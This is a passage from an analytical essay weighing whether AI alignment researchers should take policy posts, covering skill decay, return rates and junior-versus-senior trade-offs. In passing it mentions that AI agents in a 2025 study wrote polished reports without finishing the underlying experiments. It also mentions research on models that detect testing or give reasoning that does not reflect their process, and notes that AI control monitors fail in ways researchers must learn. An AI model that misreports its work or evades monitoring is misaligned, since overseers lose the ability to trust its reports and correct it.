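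The study measures the effect of changing topic, not of time away from research. A researcher who spent two years in Congress and then resumed exactly the same project would have a pivot close to zero, however rusty they were. The study is relevant only if the time away leads to a change of topic, and the penalty then comes on top of any loss of skill. The penalty can also apply to someone who never leaves research, such as a researcher who switches from training methods to the theory of neural networks, or who leaves a company's training team to test models for a government.

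Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, summarise one outside evaluation of an earlier draft. The evaluator praised the breadth of the data but thought the study said too little about the benefits of pivoting. Someone who brings a method into a new field may help that field a great deal, even if most such attempts fail. The evaluator also suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain some of the pattern. If readers take longer to find unfamiliar work, early citation counts will make it look worse than it is.

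Another criticism is that the study measures distance by journals instead of fields, which matters especially for alignment. Much alignment research appears at conferences or on websites, and a single machine-learning conference covers everything from image recognition to the theory of learning. An alignment researcher could change topic completely and still cite the same few venues. The study is good evidence that changing topic generally puts scientists at a disadvantage, but its numbers are probably a poor guide to the size of that disadvantage for any particular change within alignment.

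### Catching up with AI in 2026

Deming and Noray's data end in 2019, before AI systems could write much useful code. AI has since changed both how fast the field moves and how people learn, but few studies have directly measured how either change affects researchers returning after a break.

Research on AI control gives some idea of how fast skills go out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic now use monitors that no developer had when UK AISI began this work. A researcher who left the field then and returned in 2026 would have found that a largely theoretical subject had become practical. They would have recognized the basic idea of limiting what an untrustworthy model can do, but they would have needed to learn how the monitors now in use work and fail.

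METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so methods may start to change faster too. If two years brought as much change as four used to, only 24 of the original things in the model of 100 things would still be in use after two years away, and catching up would take about 154 working days instead of 107. The increase is well short of double because the researcher never needs to learn the methods that colleagues took up and dropped during those two years.

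AI assistants might shorten the process, since they can summarise a hundred papers, explain an unfamiliar code base, and write a first version of an experiment. If they halved the time needed to learn each new thing, the 154 days would fall to about 78, fewer than in the original example. A returning programmer may not need to master a new library if an assistant can use it correctly.

Checking whether it has done so is harder. The AI agents that Schons and colleagues tested in 2025 often wrote a coherent report without finishing the experiment behind it. Later models are much better, but a returning researcher should still worry about this kind of failure. Someone two years behind might be satisfied with a report that reads well and not notice, as an up-to-date researcher would, that the main result is missing. An assistant also can't supply a company's unpublished results or a list of the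 ideas a team has already tried and dropped.

AI could also make this kind of break less damaging by changing which abilities matter. If AI writes nearly all the code, a returning researcher's rusty coding hardly matters, since their colleagues no longer write much code either. More then depends on choosing problems and judging evidence. Whether that helps depends on how much of that judgment researchers retain while away. Judgment based on general reasoning should survive two years of policy work without experiments, but a feel for what current models do can probably only come from using them.

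### Which policy jobs preserve skill

A technical post in government slows both kinds of loss. Someone who tests models at UK AISI writes code, designs experiments and works with recent systems, so they forget little, and they learn many of the new methods because the job requires them. A congressional staff member might spend a week negotiating the wording of a bill, and wouldn't need to read the latest paper on hidden aims in models for work.

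Suppose the tester forgets 2% a year and misses new methods at a rate of 10% a year, while the staff member keeps the model's original rates of 10% and 30%.

| After two years | Government tester | Congressional staff member |
|---|---|---|
| New things to learn | 19 | 51 |
| Old things to relearn | 3 | 9 |
| Working days to catch up | about 40 | about 107 |
| Research lost, at half speed while catching up | 0.08 years | 0.2 years |

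A tester keeps only the skills the job uses. As with the military doctors and their neglected procedures, someone who spends two years testing finished models may become excellent at it and forget how to train one. The rates in the table are too optimistic for testers who plan to return to research on training methods. They are also too optimistic for testers without early access to the newest models, who will learn about them at the same time as everyone else.

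Promotion can have a similar effect. Advising many teams, as Irving came to do, helps a researcher stay informed about current results but leaves less time for hands-on work. A researcher comparing two government posts should ask how many days a week they would spend running experiments, and whether that would change after a promotion.

In this example, even the staff member loses little research while getting back up to speed. Spread over a two-year post, the 0.2 years of lost research add 0.1 units to the yearly loss, compared with 0.6 units a year in the earlier example for research missed during the post itself. The technical post's bigger advantage is that some research continues during it. Skill decay would matter much more if it kept the researcher from getting a research job again.

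## How hard it is to return to research

A researcher can start catching up only once someone employs them to do research again. In the earlier example, a congressional staff member who found a research job at once lost about 0.2 years of research through rusty skills. If a researcher would otherwise have spent another eight years in alignment and produced 0.6 units of research a year that nobody else would make up, a 20% chance of being unable to return means an expected loss of 0.2 × 8 × 0.6 = 0.96 units. That is nearly five times the loss from rusty skills, so L depends mostly on the chance of return.

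### Barriers other than lost skill

University hiring committees and grant panels look closely at an applicant's recent papers, and someone who has spent two years working in Congress may have none. Alignment teams outside universities probably care less about recent papers than about the personal endorsements that MATS Research's interviewees valued. Former colleagues can still recommend a researcher after two years, but only for work done before the move to policy.

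Government testers have recent work but may not be able to show it to anyone. CAISI stopped publishing its test results in 2026, so a tester there could do a year of excellent work that no future employer can read. Companies restrict publication too. Willison (2025) notes in *Career Update* that Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic partly because he was frustrated by how hard it was to publish his research. For an industry researcher, the relevant comparison is therefore between a government post's publication rules and their current employer's, which may be stricter than a university's.

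The researcher's old job may also be gone. If a good successor takes over, less research is lost during the policy post, but the team has less reason to take the researcher back. Failing to return to that team then matters less, because the successor is doing much of the work. More research is lost if the team drops the project, because nobody continues the work and the researcher has no job to return to.

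Lower pay in policy mainly discourages researchers from leaving research. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares that they earn over several years, and people who resign usually give up the shares they haven't yet earned. Lower pay becomes a barrier to returning if the researcher runs down their savings and can't afford a long job search or a poorly paid research fellowship. This risk depends on the post. The Horizon Fellowship, which places people with technical expertise in American policy jobs for one or two years, pays from $78,000 to more than $190,000 depending on experience, according to a Rutgers job listing. High salaries in industry may also draw someone back to an AI company to do product work, which would not restore the lost alignment research.

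The rules on moving from government to industry restrict research jobs less than one might expect. American law permanently bars former federal employees from representing others before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, in which they played a substantial part. It also bars former senior officials from lobbying their old agency for at least a year. Neither rule prevents former officials from running experiments at a company. British civil servants may need permission to take some jobs after leaving, and the government can impose conditions or a waiting period.

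The job search can cause more trouble than the new job. Federal employees who are negotiating with a possible employer generally have to stay out of official work that affects its finances. A government model tester who applies to three AI companies might have to stop working on all three companies' models, which would reveal the search to colleagues months before the tester leaves.

### Unable or unwilling to return

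Some researchers could return but no longer want to, because they enjoy policy work or have come to think it matters more. The research is lost whether people can't return or choose not to, but only those who want to return and can't would regret it. Those who stay by choice also add more years of valuable policy work.

It can be hard to tell whether people stay out of research because they don't want to return or because returning is difficult. For *Turning Points*, an article about scientists who leave the laboratory, Kreeger interviewed Janet Joy, who had left neuroscience for a post at the US National Research Council in 1995. Seven years later, Joy said she had no plans to return. But she thought she could only go back as a postdoctoral trainee, because she would need to refresh her knowledge, and she had "no desire to go back to that status". She might have answered differently if offered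 a senior research post. People may stop wanting to return partly because returning would mean a demotion, so surveying them only about whether they want to return will understate the barriers.

Most published return rates combine the two groups. These invented figures show two ways in which a quarter of 100 people might return:

| | Few want to return | Many want to return |
|---|---|---|
| People who took policy posts | 100 | 100 |
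| Want to return | 30 | 75 |
| Do return | 25 | 25 |
| Success rate among those who want to | 83% | 33% |

The success rate in the last row is the relevant figure for a researcher who is confident they will want to return, but the studies below mostly measure the share of everyone who left that came back.

### Scientists who stopped publishing

Publication records give the most discouraging figures. In *Comeback or dropout*, Gayen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used AMiner, a database strongest in computer science, to follow 113,637 researchers through the first ten years of their careers. Of these researchers, 89% went three years in a row without publishing, and about 90% of that group dropped out.

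*Bridging Through Absence* (Chakraborty, Jana and Gayen, 2026), a second study of the same data by some of the same researchers, compared 1,425 people who resumed publishing after a gap of three years or more with 11,351 who did not. About 11% of this combined group returned, which fits the earlier rate, but the number of returners is much smaller than the earlier figures imply. If 89% of the 113,637 had a gap and a tenth of those came back, there should be about 10,000 returners. The 2026 study included only returners who had been substantially active early on, which may explain part of the difference.

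Neither study gives a good estimate of an alignment researcher's chance of returning. A student who publishes one paper from a master's thesis and then becomes a programmer counts as a dropout, even if they never wanted a research career. Many people leave soon after they first publish. *Quantifying attrition in science* (Kwiek and Szymula, 2024) tracked 142,776 scientists in 38 countries who first published in 2000. About a third had stopped publishing within five years, and about half within ten.

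Publishing is also a poor measure of whether someone is doing research. These records don't distinguish an engineer who spends a decade on unpublished experiments at a company from one who has left science. They might also miss an alignment researcher whose results appear only on a website. Chakraborty and colleagues may also have overcounted returns, because they required only one paper after the gap, and that paper could be an old project that a coauthor finished.

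The data ended in 2014, so someone who stopped publishing in 2010 and resumed in 2016 counts as a dropout. Those who did return had been away for an average of 6.2 years, much longer than a typical policy fellowship. A researcher who takes a two-year policy post may have papers from earlier work coming out during the first year, so they might never have a three-year gap.

In the 2026 study, Chakraborty and colleagues did barely better than guessing when they tried to tell returners from dropouts by their number of papers and their h-index (a common measure of citations). They did much better using the range of research communities people had engaged with before returning and how irregularly they published. Returners had engaged with about 75 communities on average, compared with 33 for dropouts. Someone known in several areas may have more teams to approach, but may also just be more attached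 to research. The irregular publishing might mean that many returners had paused and resumed before.

### Scientists whose grants were interrupted

Better evidence on cause and effect comes from scientists who did not choose their interruption. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied laboratories with R01 grants, the main type of NIH research grant. These usually last four or five years before the laboratory has to apply for renewal. The study included only grants that the NIH eventually renewed. For about a fifth of these, the new money arrived more than 30 days late, sometimes because Congress had passed the federal budget late or because the laboratory had to resubmit its application.

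The study used university payment records to find who worked in each laboratory, then followed them through American tax and employment records from 2005 to 2018. Its main sample had about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories that relied on a single R01 grant. It compared people whose funding lapsed with people in similar laboratories whose funding continued.

After an interruption, staff were 3 percentage points more likely to have no US earnings, and the difference lasted at least five years. In laboratories without an interruption, the share of people with no US earnings rose from 4.2% just before the grant expired to 12.3% five years later, so an interruption increased the normal rise by nearly 40%. Census records indicated that about half of the additional people without US earnings had left the country. Almost nine in ten of this additional group published nothing in a given year, so most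 had not simply continued their research abroad.

Those who kept working in the United States earned about 20% less over the next five years than peers who had no interruption. They were also more likely to start a new job at a university, and had not left for better-paid jobs in industry. Tham and colleagues think many had been pushed into less stable academic careers.

After a funding interruption, graduate students and postdocs were 6.1 percentage points more likely to have no American earnings, while faculty showed no clear change in employment or pay. Interruptions also did not affect employment in laboratories with more than one R01, where another grant could cover salaries. People with a secure contract or a second source of money seem to have been able to wait for the funding to resume.

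The effect on university careers was less lasting. Immediately after the interruption, staff in the affected laboratories were 5 percentage points less likely to work at an American university, but the gap closed after two years because their uninterrupted peers left too. Many of those who left would have done so anyway, only later.

This study largely avoids the self-selection that distorts publication records, since staff did not choose to lose their funding. But it measures where people were working after losing funding, and doesn't follow people who left research and then tried to return. A researcher in a policy job is also under less pressure to take the first job available, because they have a salary and usually know when the post will end. The effect on faculty is the closer guide for someone who keeps a contract with their old employer, and the effect on postdocs is closer for someone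 who resigns from a temporary research job.

Delays of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. This may mean that losing the job matters more than how long someone is away, although the estimates for each group were imprecise. If so, a two-year absence with a job to return to could be safer than a three-month gap without one.

### Scientists who took policy fellowships

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs a programme that places scientists in the federal government for a year at a time. Like alignment researchers who move into policy, its fellows chose to do so. According to AAAS's *Alumni Career & Peer Support Resources*, about half of each class stays in policy when the fellowship ends, a quarter returns to its previous field, and the rest try something new. AAAS's *Program History* lists 281 fellows in the 2024–2025 class, so about 70 would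 return to their previous field from a class of that size.

AAAS doesn't explain how it calculated these shares, and people who returned to their field may not have returned to research. The count could include a chemist who became a manager at a chemical company. The figures also describe what people do immediately after the fellowship. *Science fellows find policy “a perfect fit”* (Matthews, 2012) describes Ashley White, a materials scientist who had gone from a fellowship in a senator's office to another at the NSF but intended to return to academia. She would presumably count as staying in policy, even if she returned to academia a year later.

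Many fellows didn't want to return to research. Anna Quider, an astronomer whom Matthews interviewed, had decided about halfway through graduate school that she didn't want a traditional academic career. Another fellow, TJ Augustine, saw the programme as the most direct route for scientists into policy. More than a quarter of fellows could therefore probably have returned if they had wanted to. At least one, the plasma physicist Laura Berzak Hopkins, returned quickly, going from her fellowship in Congress to a research position at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The shares may have changed since the 2025 upheaval in the federal government, which AAAS (2025) said was affecting current fellows and alumni.

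However, self-selection doesn't explain everything. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) followed 2,141 applicants to four American public service fellowships, none of them specifically for scientists, and compared the fellows with finalists who did not take part. Just after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to work in government, and some of the difference remained eight years after the programme began. Finalists were 12 points more likely than fellows to work in education or academia.

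The finalists had also wanted government work, and 57% of them later did some. Even so, taking the fellowship seems to have changed people's careers considerably, though the programmes may have picked the most committed finalists, which would exaggerate the effect. Linos and colleagues could not tell whether fellows stayed because they grew to like government or because having one government job made it easier to get another. A researcher who sincerely plans to leave after a year should expect that plan to weaken.

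Technology policy fellowships publish figures on who stays in policy, but little on who returns to research. In a notice Binghamton University reposted as *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), Horizon reports that more than 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs, so at most a tenth can have gone straight back to research. But Horizon presents its fellowship as the start of a career in public service, so it attracts people who want one.

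TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, had placed 123 fellows by 2025, and 30 of them became full-time congressional staff. It has reported that two-thirds of its alumni work in the public sector or on social impact. Up to a third may have gone elsewhere, but few of them may have been researchers to begin with. Joel Burke, for example, worked at an AI start-up before his fellowship and returned to the technology industry afterwards, but to work on AI policy at Mozilla rather than on research.

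### People who left UK AISI

Former UK AISI staff would be the best group to study, but there seems to be no public count of how many have returned to research. Irving left to found an alignment nonprofit. Peter Wallich, once a senior adviser on AI risk at the institute, now manages research programmes at Constellation and mentors safety researchers, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Managing and mentoring keep him close to research, but they are different from returning to one's own.

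Leaving government is not always evidence of a return to research. For example, UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reports that Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped to create the institute, left after two years as a government policy adviser. Counting everyone who leaves government as a returning researcher would make returning look easier than it is. Collecting announcements of new research jobs would have the same effect, because people seldom announce that alignment teams have rejected them.

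UK AISI could learn much more by asking former technical staff whether they wanted a research job, how many they applied for, and how long it took to get one. The institute is large enough that even a short survey would soon improve on the evidence above.

### Making it easier to return

Researchers who keep publishing while they work in policy avoid a gap in their record and stay known to other researchers. Some government posts allow this. *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an advertisement for UK AISI's Model Transparency team, describes work on models that detect when they are being tested, and on written reasoning that doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer. The team shares its findings publicly, as well as with AI companies and allied governments. Someone who left after two years could show an alignment team recent work on problems it cares about. In a post with little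 technical work, a researcher could still write an occasional paper with former colleagues, if both employers allow it.

Researchers don't have to compete for a new job if their employer holds the old one open. NSF rotators keep a university post to go back to, and the experience of faculty in the grant study suggests that this security helps. The agreement should specify what the researcher will work on when they return. Otherwise, a company that closes its alignment team could honour a promise of "a job" by offering one in product development. It also helps to agree in advance whether the researcher can extend the policy post without losing the job held for them, because a useful project may need a few more months.

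Chakraborty and colleagues recommend re-entry fellowships, temporary funding and mentoring for people who have no job to return to. Many existing re-entry schemes in science are for people who took time off for family or health reasons, so someone who spent the break in government may not qualify. AI safety fellowships could fill this gap, but most are for newcomers. An experienced researcher might feel the same way about joining one as Joy did about becoming a postdoc again. A better post would pay an experienced researcher's salary for six months and place the researcher on an existing team, which could then decide whether to keep them.

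Whether such a post is worth funding depends on who gets it. If it raises a researcher's chance of returning from 60% to 80%, and they would then do five years of research worth 0.6 units a year, it adds 0.6 units on average. The funder gets the equivalent of about seven months of the researcher's own output for six months' salary, plus whatever they produce during the post. Raising the chance from 85% to 90% would add less than two months. The money would do the most good for people who have tried to return and failed, and a funder could find them by asking alignment teams which former officials they nearly hired.

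## Junior and senior researchers compared

Nearly every term in the formula depends on the researcher's seniority. Junior researchers here are those in their first few years of alignment research, who mostly carry out projects that other people have designed. Senior researchers choose the problems and supervise the people working on them.

### The terms for each group

A senior researcher's r is larger because it includes what they add to a whole team. It is also harder to replace, because a team that loses its lead may have to drop the research programme, whereas it can advertise for a new junior researcher. ARC, however, carried on after Christiano left.

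Seniority affects L, the research lost after the post, in two opposing ways. Senior researchers have a reputation that helps them return to research, and Irving and Christiano both went from government to leading a research organisation. A junior researcher with one or two papers has much less to show after two years away. But each year of delay in returning loses more research if the researcher is senior, and senior researchers may find that their old team has broken up.

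Government officials are more likely to listen to someone who has led a well-known team. A junior recruit has no such authority and may spend most of the first year learning the job. But the senior researcher's advantage is smaller than it looks, because research experience does not teach anyone how a ministry works. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes the research lead these organisations want as a recognised expert with publications and collaborators, and the policy lead as someone who has worked directly with government and knows how to get a memo to the right person. A senior alignment researcher fits the first description but may be nearly a beginner at policy work.

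80,000 Hours notes that the pay gap between industry and policy widens with seniority. This discourages other people from applying for senior technical posts in policy, so the runner-up may be weak, or there may be none, while junior posts attract plenty of recent graduates.

It is less clear which group has the higher q. A senior appointee can negotiate the terms of the job but is more exposed to politics, as Burns found. A junior tester is unlikely to attract the White House's attention but can still waste two years under a director who ignores the team's results.

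### A worked example

Here, one unit is a year's output of a typical new alignment researcher. Earlier examples used a year of the researcher's own direct output, but comparing two people requires a common unit. All the numbers are invented.

| | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Years in the post (T) | 2 | 2 |
| Research value per year (r) | 1 | 5 |
| Part that other people make up (r0) | 0.8 | 2 |
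| Research lost after the post (L) | 0.3 | 2 |
| Share of the post's promise realised (q) | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The break-even value is (r − r0 + L/T) / q:

Junior: (1 − 0.8 + 0.3/2) / 0.8 = 0.35 / 0.8 ≈ 0.44

Senior: (5 − 2 + 2/2) / 0.8 = 4 / 0.8 = 5

Each year in government, the junior researcher has to add policy value worth about five months of a new researcher's work, while the senior researcher has to add five years' worth, more than 11 times as much. The gap is smaller when each is measured against their own output. The senior researcher then has to add the equivalent of a full year of their own work, and the junior researcher less than half a year.

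Halving q to 0.4 doubles both thresholds, to about 0.88 for the junior researcher and 10 for the senior one. If the extra political risk applied only to the senior post, the senior threshold would be almost 23 times the junior one.

A senior researcher may add much more in government than a junior one, so a high threshold is not by itself a reason to stay in research. As a rough guide, employers in the Rethink Priorities survey valued getting their first choice instead of their second about five times as highly, on average, for a senior hire as for a junior one. If government posts were similar, a senior researcher would add about five times as much as a junior one but would need to add 11 times as much to justify the move, so a move that was barely worthwhile for the junior researcher would be a clear mistake for the senior one.

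The comparison changes if the senior post would otherwise stay empty. Employers valued filling an empty senior role about 16 times as highly as getting their first choice for a junior one, which is more than enough to offset the difference. So a senior researcher considering an offer should find out whether there is a credible second candidate, which a junior researcher can usually assume.

### What makes the senior threshold so high

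Changing the junior researcher into the senior one in steps shows how much each assumption contributes.

| Step | Break-even value |
|---|---|
| Junior researcher | 0.44 |
| Multiply r, r0 and L by five | 2.19 |
| Let other people make up 40% of the research instead of 80% | 4.69 |
| Raise L from 1.5 to 2 | 5.00 |

The threshold depends mostly on the assumption that a senior researcher is worth five new ones. Senior researchers are also harder to replace, which roughly doubles the threshold again, while the difficulty of returning to research hardly affects it. If a senior researcher were worth only two new ones, with everything else in proportion, the threshold would be 2.

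No one has measured this ratio for alignment researchers. The employers in the same survey valued filling a senior role about 5.3 times as highly as filling a junior one, but that is only a rough guide. The ratio must also vary a lot among senior researchers, since some run large teams whose members would do nearly as well without them.

For a given person, the replacement rate can matter as much as anything else:

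| Share of research that other people make up | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.44 | 7.50 |
| 40% | 0.94 | 5.00 |
| 80% | 0.44 | 2.50 |
| 95% | 0.25 | 1.56 |

On these numbers, a junior researcher whom nobody would replace still has a lower threshold than a senior one whose work others would almost entirely replace. A junior researcher should still ask who, if anyone, would take over their work, because the answer could change their threshold nearly sixfold.

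### Too many beginners and too few leads

For juniors, 80% seems a reasonable guess given the number of applicants. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026), 2,210 people completed applications for its summer 2026 training programme, up from 1,184 four cohorts earlier. The programme made about 120 offers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports roughly twentyfold growth in applications over three years, presumably counting from an earlier, smaller cohort. MATS accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022 and about 4% in summer 2025.

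A long queue of applicants doesn't guarantee a good replacement. MATS (2026) compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. In three cohorts, the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. Scores on a timed coding test predicted admission quite well but had no relation to mentors' later ratings.

If the programme can't tell in advance which of its fellows will do best, the person just below the cut may be about as good as the one just above it, which would make r0 high for a typical fellow. But this doesn't show that the thousandth applicant would do as well as the hundredth, because mentors rated only the people who got in, and they almost never chose applicants from the bottom of the final round.

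People who know the programme disagree about the quality of recent fellows. One critic, who recruits for another organisation in the field, thinks the typical fellow has become worse, and estimated that half of fellows finish the programme unable to explain why AI might threaten human survival. A member of the MATS team replied that this was wrong and that mentors' ratings and measures of technical ability had risen. In the 2026 analysis, average ratings were about level, between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. The two sides partly want different things from fellows. A team that needs someone to run experiments can easily replace a junior researcher from this pool, but a team that hoped the researcher would eventually choose what it works on may have more trouble.

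Few AI safety jobs are open to beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. About four of them (6%) were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. Among advertisements that stated a minimum amount of experience, the median was four years. The sample is small, the senior titles include chiefs of staff as well as researchers, and most of the other titles did not indicate seniority. Organisations also fill many senior posts without advertising them.

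The shortage of senior people partly causes the surplus of junior ones. MATS's interviews in late 2025 found that organisations with money to hire often had nobody to supervise new staff, because each senior researcher can mentor only so many people before quality drops. These organisations therefore looked for recruits who needed almost no supervision. Hiring managers likewise told BlueDot Impact that they wanted people who could lead work independently from the start. Some larger organisations had room for more staff but could not get the posts approved, so supervision isn't the only limit.

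The surplus of juniors therefore does little to make up for the loss of a senior researcher. When a junior researcher leaves for government, many people want the free place, but if the supervisor leaves, the place itself may disappear. The summer 2026 programme had 100 mentors for 120 fellows, according to MATS. If a mentor withdrew and wasn't replaced, the field would lose about one new researcher's training each round, as well as the mentor's own work.

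AI may widen the difference. Organisations told MATS that within two to five years they expected to need fewer juniors to carry out technical work. They had found that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while beginners often accept it and build on it. If AI halved the value of a junior researcher's work, with r0 and L falling in proportion, the junior threshold would also halve, to about 0.22. But future leads can only come from today's juniors, so a field that stops hiring juniors will later have too few leads.

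### How many useful years are left

A researcher who expects AI to take over alignment research soon has less to lose by not returning to it. Suppose each researcher has a 20% chance of never returning, and L consists only of the research lost in that case. If research by people stops mattering just as the post ends, L is zero and the thresholds are 0.25 for the junior and 3.75 for the senior. With eight useful years after the post, the thresholds are 0.45 and 6.75, and with 15 years, they are about 0.63 and 9.4. Going from zero to 15 useful years therefore multiplies each threshold by only about 2.5.

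For a junior researcher, this calculation counts the years spent in government as lost years of beginner's research, worth 1 unit each, but a two-year delay pushes back the whole research career. If that career has to end at a fixed date, such as when AI can do the work, the person loses the last two years of it, when they would have been at their best.

One participant in a 2022 discussion of careers in AI safety tried to estimate the effect of starting a year late. The participant assumed that AI had a 5% chance each year of making further work pointless, and that a person's productivity would grow by 30% a year until it reached 100 times its starting level. On these assumptions, a one-year delay reduces the person's total output by 6.6%, far more than the first year's work would contribute. A year spent elsewhere makes up for that loss if it makes the person about 7% more productive afterwards,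 and a year in government could plausibly do that for someone who returns to work on evaluations.

How much this raises the junior threshold depends on the chance of becoming a senior researcher. If a junior were certain to reach the level of the senior in the example, moving would lose two years of work worth 3 units each that nobody else made up, and the threshold would be 3.75 instead of 0.44. If one junior in ten reaches that level and the rest stay at the junior level, the threshold is 0.6. The field still loses little research when a typical beginner moves, but when a beginner is clearly going to be exceptional, it loses nearly as much as when a senior researcher moves, even though nothing in the beginner's record shows it yet.

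The number of years left also affects what the junior can achieve in policy. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, co-founder Benjamin Todd said that companies might automate AI research within a couple of years or in the early 2030s, or that progress might stall for perhaps decades. He suggested that someone who has spent ten years working their way up in government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. Those figures are only his impression, but even a fraction of that difference would make time very valuable to a junior.

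In the invented example below, a junior researcher moves into policy permanently, and q is 0.8. In the first year they add nothing beyond what the next-best hire would, but their added contribution grows by 0.25 units each year. The research lost is 0.2 units in the first year and grows by 0.1 each year, because they would have improved as a researcher too.

| Useful years left | Policy value gained | Research lost | Net gain |
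|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 6.5 | 2.5 |

A junior researcher's move into policy can do harm over two years but good over ten. The time horizon matters less for senior researchers because they bring much of their authority with them. Todd similarly concludes that established people can concentrate on the shortest scenario, while younger people should usually plan for a somewhat longer one that gives them time to become useful, accepting some risk of arriving too late.

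Another writer on AI policy, also in 2026, thinks beginners can matter much sooner. The writer says many policy questions are so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start, and has seen people go from knowing very little to being among the top experts on a narrow topic within 12 months. If so, the first two years could be much more productive than the table shows. But people who rise this fast are also more likely to be noticed. The writer sensibly advises beginners to study how they did it, but doesn't estimate how many others tried.

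### The 2022 argument for trying research first

Much of the public advice to beginners comes from a few online exchanges. In 2022 Trevor Levin, then organising student groups, argued that most people starting out in effective altruism should try technical AI safety research for at least a few months. Levin estimated that only 100 to 200 people did it full time, which was probably an underestimate.

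The argument was that people can't know whether they would be very good at something until they try it. They should therefore start with the work that would do the most good if they turned out to be very good at it, and move to the next option only when they have evidence of a poor fit. Under this argument, technical research came first because policy work would succeed only if researchers eventually solved the technical problem.

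Levin allowed for exceptions, including people with weak quantitative skills and people who already had something very valuable to do. Levin also took seriously some researchers' belief that only a handful of extraordinary minds would make progress, in which case a merely very good researcher should go into governance. Others thought that very good engineers and experimenters were already contributing. Levin leaned towards the second view and was about 70% confident that more than half of people early in their careers should try research.

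A policy practitioner with over three years' experience objected that it was far from obvious that becoming the 200th technical researcher was better than becoming the 25th person in applied policy. By this person's rough count, only about 25 people were doing relevant, high-quality work on AI policy, which was lower than other estimates because it left out the more academic research on AI strategy. The practitioner also rejected the third step, because a government may have to make companies adopt a safety method even after researchers have found one. With nuclear weapons, decades had sometimes passed between having a safety measure and adopting it.

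Levin had also recommended that people heading for policy first get a fairly deep knowledge of safety research. The practitioner thought this would take time they needed for learning policy. In three years, the practitioner had never needed to tell good safety research from bad, and would have asked three to five trusted people if necessary. The practitioner already had more than three times as much essential reading each week as time to do it, and thought that perhaps a quarter of people in AI policy should know the technical field well and the rest could rely on them.

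Levin accepted most of this and crossed out several claims in the original post, but pointed out that someone who relies on experts still has to judge which ones to trust. That is fair, but it supports getting a basic grounding more than spending months on research. The practitioner also specialised in something other than safety research. An official who had to judge whether a company's safety argument was sound would need that knowledge much more often.

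In May 2023 Levin withdrew the conclusion and argued that most people early in their careers should try to contribute to AI governance, unless they have outstanding research talent or are a very strong fit for something else. Levin had come to see governance as more tractable and alignment research as less so. Levin, who posts as tlevin, now works on US policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

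Levin kept the first two steps of the argument and changed only what went at the top of the list. The method's result therefore depends heavily on a judgement that can reverse within a year, and a beginner who follows it should treat the result as tentative. The headcounts in the exchange are also out of date. Non-technical staff have since grown much faster in number than technical staff, so the argument from the 25th person no longer works as it did. The exception for outstanding researchers has held up better, and it matches the calculation above, in which the junior threshold depends mainly on the chance of becoming someone hard to replace.

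### Ngo's advice

Richard Ngo, who has worked on both alignment and AI governance, thinks the difference between being a great fit and a mediocre fit matters more than other differences between most pairs of jobs in the field. He advises beginners to look for work that gives them quick feedback, preferably a concrete project.

He thinks the main limit in alignment research is mentorship, so a beginner's first priority should be finding the best possible mentor, even one outside the field. He also advises beginners to work directly with neural networks and warns them against planning to do purely conceptual work, which he considers useless until somebody turns it into code or proofs. He thinks they can start with first-year university mathematics and learn the rest as they go.

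In governance research, he recommends choosing one narrow topic and trying to become an expert on it. He lists about two dozen topics that he wishes had a world expert, such as tracking AI chips around the world or detecting whether someone has tampered with a training run. He thinks a newcomer could plausibly write something that advances knowledge of one of these topics within six months. 80,000 Hours agrees that one substantial, widely read analysis can quickly make someone a credible voice, even without much of a CV.

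If this is right, p − p0 needn't be small for a junior researcher, because the next-best hire on a topic nobody has studied won't have studied it either. But this advantage applies mostly to think tanks and research groups, where one person can specialize in a subject, while a junior official works on whatever the office needs that week. Ngo says government jobs are outside his expertise, and suggests only general advice on policy careers, short master's degrees and fellowships.

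His emphasis on fit addresses a weakness in the worked example, which gives everyone at the same level the same numbers. A junior researcher who dislikes debugging but enjoys explaining results to non-specialists might have an r of 0.5 and be the best candidate for a policy post. They can't learn this from the averages, and may not know it until they have tried both kinds of work.

### Research first or policy first

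Many beginners plan to build a technical record before moving into policy. The main argument for this order is that the record is useful later. Levin also thought it was easier to start in technical research and switch to policy than to do the reverse. The low return rates among scientists who enter government suggest the same, although many of those scientists did not want to go back.

Suppose someone has eight useful years and spends four in research and four in policy. In this invented example, four years as a beginner add a total of 2 units in research or 1.5 in policy, beyond what others would have done. Suppose also that a technical record adds another 0.5 units to each later year in policy, while policy experience adds nothing to later research.

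| | Research first | Policy first |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of work matter for all eight years | 2 + 1.5 + 2 = 5.5 | 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 |
| Governments make the important decisions in the first four years | 2 | 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 |

Doing research before moving into policy is clearly better if there is time for the technical record to become useful, but worse if the important rules are settled while the person is still building that record. It is therefore the wrong choice for someone who thinks the next few years will determine how governments treat AI for a long time.

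The size of the bonus is also doubtful, because a relevant degree may give the person most of the benefit before they start the four years of research. The policy practitioner who answered Levin said that a graduate degree or a job at a well-known company can help a policy career, while three months of private study won't, and may leave an odd gap on the CV. Long research experience adds much more in the few posts that involve judging whether a model can be trusted.

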